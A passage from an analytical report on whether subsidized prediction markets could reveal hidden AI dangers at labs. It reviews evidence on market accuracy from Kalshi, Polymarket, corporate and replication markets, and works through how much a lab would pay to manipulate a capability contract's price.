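The best available accuracy figures combine many subjects. Asterisk's analysis started with about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and kept 6,797 that might be useful to somebody, of which 5,703 had settled. More heavily traded contracts were more accurate among those that ran for at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship between trading and accuracy for shorter contracts. The useful contracts became more accurate until early 2025 and have not improved since.

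The analysis doesn't score AI contracts separately, and scoring a few dozen of them would give only a rough answer. The 90-day result is mildly encouraging for the capability contract, which would run for months, and less so for weekly contracts on which model is best. But heavily traded questions also get more news coverage and outside analysis, so the result doesn't prove that a subsidy would improve accuracy.

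Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compares the prices of some contracts on other scientific subjects with experts' estimates. In June 2026 Polymarket traders put the chance that the year would be the hottest on record at 34%, and Kalshi traders put it at 32%. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%. Prices looked less sensible after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May. Polymarket traders put the chance of an official pandemic declaration that year at 19%, and the price later fell to 5%. An infectious-disease researcher called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low".

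These comparisons measure agreement with experts, not accuracy. Still, a new AI danger would probably resemble the hantavirus case more than the temperature record, because traders would have a frightening headline and few past cases to learn from.

### Company markets at Google and Ford

Companies have tested whether markets can collect what their staff know. Google let all employees trade on whether it would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to forecast weekly sales of six models. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that Ford's market had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company's expert forecasts. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

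Managers at Google sometimes learned unwelcome things from the company's prediction markets. In one case, the company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. Another executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers changed the plan for the new team and the type of candidate they wanted, and filled the job that quarter.

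However, the people closest to a project were not the best source. Team members and their friends made 10% of the trades on their own projects, but they leaned towards optimism and didn't reliably make money. Long-serving software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic and more profitable. In an internal market on late safety tests, engineers from a neighboring team might therefore be more willing than the testers to bet on bad news, if they could find out what had happened.

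Google's markets covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, but some projects were too confidential to show to every employee. A lab could easily treat its most worrying test results as too confidential as well.

### Markets on whether studies replicate

Scientists have also traded on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. These markets are the closest in design to the sponsor's. They used the LMSR, and the organizers gave traders tokens they could later exchange for money.

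*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects that ran prediction markets on whether published findings would replicate. They covered 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The final price was on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings. Prices were too high overall, averaging 63% when 49% of the findings replicated.

The same scientists answered a survey before trading. Their average survey answer was on the correct side of 50% for 66% of the findings, so the markets were right about eight more of the 103 findings. The correlation between forecasts and results was almost the same for both, at 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for the survey. The survey alone therefore provided most of the information that the markets did.

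A larger American program compared a market with structured group discussion. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the market was right 78% of the time and the discussion groups 76%. The researchers checked the forecasts against 37 replications, so the difference amounts to one finding. Three automated methods, including a market of bots, were not consistently effective. However, the program began in 2019, and today's AI models are far more capable.

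*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) again found that markets have some predictive power, but concluded that repeating an experiment is much more informative than forecasting its result. By the same reasoning, a sponsor that can afford to run the network-attack exercise should usually run it and use a market only for questions that no available test can answer.

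### Economic statistics on Kalshi

Markets with much more money behind them also tend to match or slightly beat good alternatives. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with standard economic forecasts. Kalshi's median forecast on the day of the release missed headline inflation by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. For unemployment, the errors were 0.107 and 0.109.

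At every Federal Reserve meeting in the study, the Fed chose the interest rate that had the highest probability on Kalshi the day before. Kalshi's advantage over interest-rate futures came from the September 2024 meeting, when its traders favored the half-point cut that the Fed made. Five months ahead, Kalshi was about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of professionals.

Kalshi's forecasts were useful mainly because they updated continuously and showed the whole range of outcomes that traders thought possible. A sponsor watching for AI dangers might value that too, but only if traders pay attention between announcements.

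### Rare, secret and disputed facts

Nobody has tested markets on facts as rare, secret and disputed as those the sponsor wants to learn about AI labs. In the replication markets, about half of the replications succeeded, so researchers could judge the forecasts after 103 questions. A sponsor that ran 20 contracts priced at 5 cents on the dollar should expect one event if the prices were right, and two if the true chance were 10%. It would need well over a hundred unrelated contracts to distinguish these cases with much confidence.

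Secrecy creates a different problem, because a lab that has cut its tests short has a strong incentive to hide it. By contrast, a government statistics office publishes the inflation rate whether or not traders predicted it, the replication teams published their failures, and CAIS was about to publish the secret that the Manifold traders revealed.

The studies also used questions whose answers few people would dispute. The replication projects set a statistical threshold for success in advance, and economic contracts settle on official numbers. If a lab disputed an auditor's finding, traders could argue over how the practice contract should settle, as they did on Polymarket over whether Zelensky's outfit counted as a suit.

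A sponsor could start building a record with many cheap contracts on lab facts that will soon be public, such as which category of cyber risk a lab's next system card will give a model. These contracts would settle within months and show whether traders understand AI labs at all, but not whether they can detect something that a lab successfully hides.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

A lab that can't keep a problem secret might try to manipulate the market price so that people who rely on it don't notice the problem. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave traders partial clues to an asset's value and paid some of them extra if the price was high. These manipulators offered to pay more for the asset, but the other traders knew about the bonus and would sell only at higher prices. Prices were as accurate as without manipulators.

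Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, explained how manipulation could even help. Someone who trades to move the price, regardless of the truth, tends to lose money to people who know better. This gives other traders a reason to become informed. In their model, prices can become more accurate on average when traders are less certain what price the manipulator wants.

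In later, less reassuring experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could make it useless as a forecast and mislead the people relying on it. Porter also co-authored the earlier experiment, so the results probably differed more because of the manipulators' money and motives than because of the researchers' views. An AI lab that wanted to protect a product launch would be well funded and strongly motivated.

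The basic laboratory result is also less secure than it once seemed. The 2006 experiment built on a 1988 design in which traders combined their separate clues into an accurate price. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a larger attempt to reproduce the 1988 result mostly failed. The researchers got accurate prices after changing some of the market's features, so a sponsor shouldn't assume that every market with informed traders will combine what they know.

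### Small bets that lasted for two months

Laboratory markets last minutes and have only a few traders, often students. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on a much larger scale by betting in real Manifold markets, many about AI. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing.

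The bets, none of which cost more than about $2 in play money, opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had not fully corrected the prices.

Earlier work had suggested that such effects vanish quickly. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets at racetracks in the 1990s and then canceled them, the odds recovered within about 20 minutes. But horse races are familiar and frequent, so bettors have a good idea of what the odds should be. Many Manifold traders had little information besides the current price. If they took the new price as evidence, they had less reason to move it back.

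Markets with more traders recovered faster. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. Recovery was 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, most of the effect remained after a week.

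Manipulation also had effects that lasted for days when real money was at stake. In a second experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices up or down by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of about $16 per market. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the markets they had pushed up stayed above those they had pushed down on every day measured. They had decided in advance to record prices for only a week because 110 markets were probably too few to detect effects over a longer period.

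The researchers think a determined manipulator could do better than they did, since they made only one bet in each market. But traders had no particular reason to suspect them. If people know that a lab wants a low price, they may be quicker to bet against a sudden fall. The main experiment also included few markets with prices near zero, where many contracts on AI dangers would trade.

### What a lab would pay to lower the price

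Suppose rumors have raised the capability contract from 5% to 20%, and the lab wants to bring it back to 5% before a large customer decides whether to buy the model. With b at $33,400, the lab has to raise the odds against success from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1. It must therefore buy

b ln 4.75, or about 52,000 "no" contracts,

which cost b ln(0.20/0.05), or $46,300. If the model completes the exercise, the lab loses all of this. If it doesn't, the lab makes a profit of b ln(0.95/0.80), or $5,700.

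The lab's average cost depends on the model's true chance of success. The table also shows what a trader who knew that chance could expect to earn, with and without the lab's purchase.

| True chance of success | Lab's average gain or loss | Trader's expected profit starting from 20% | Trader's expected profit starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$3,100 | $3,100 | $0 |
| 20% | −$4,700 | $0 | $4,700 |
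| 60% | −$25,500 | $12,700 | $38,200 |
| 100% | −$46,300 | $53,700 | $100,000 |

If the true chance is 20%, the trader earns nothing without the lab's purchase, because the price is already right.

If the true chance is below about 11%, the lab makes money on average, because it has mostly corrected an exaggerated price. Above that, lowering the price costs the lab money on average, and that money goes to better-informed traders, as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts. Even a $46,300 loss would be small for a leading lab with a major contract at stake, although trading to create a false price might be illegal.

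After the lab's purchase, a trader who still thinks the probability is 20% can restore the price by buying 52,000 yes contracts for $5,700, about an eighth of what the lab staked. If someone restored the price every day for 30 days and the lab pushed it down again each time, the lab would have to stake $1.4 million and would lose $140,000 on average. A customer should therefore look at the average price over several weeks, not the price on one day.

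But the trader doesn't know why the price fell. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the lab is bluffing and the probability is still 20%, and a 50% chance that the seller has good evidence for 5%. Her estimate is then 12.5%, and she buys only until the price reaches it. Her expected profit is $1,400, and half of the drop caused by the lab remains.

New evidence would settle the question, but the manipulation adds little to the reward for finding it. A researcher who believes the chance is 20% could expect to make $16,700 by trading on the result of a perfect test before the lab's purchase, and $21,400 after it. Both amounts are less than half the $50,000 that the test in the earlier examples costs.

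A larger subsidy makes manipulation more expensive but doesn't necessarily make it easier to correct. With b at $252,000, the lab would have to stake $349,000, but the trader would need $43,300 to reverse the manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that price changes could last longer in very large markets because reversing them costs more and because an expensive trade looks more like an informed one.

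A lab could also benefit if people believed that the market was rigged. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. Managers relied on prices too little when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market. A lab facing a high price on the practice contract might therefore benefit from accusing its rivals of manipulating it.

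The sponsor could make both tactics less effective by paying a small panel of forecasters to publish their own estimate every month. Traders would have a guide besides the market price, as they did on the Manifold questions that also appeared on Metaculus, and readers could ask for an explanation whenever the price and the panel's estimate diverged.
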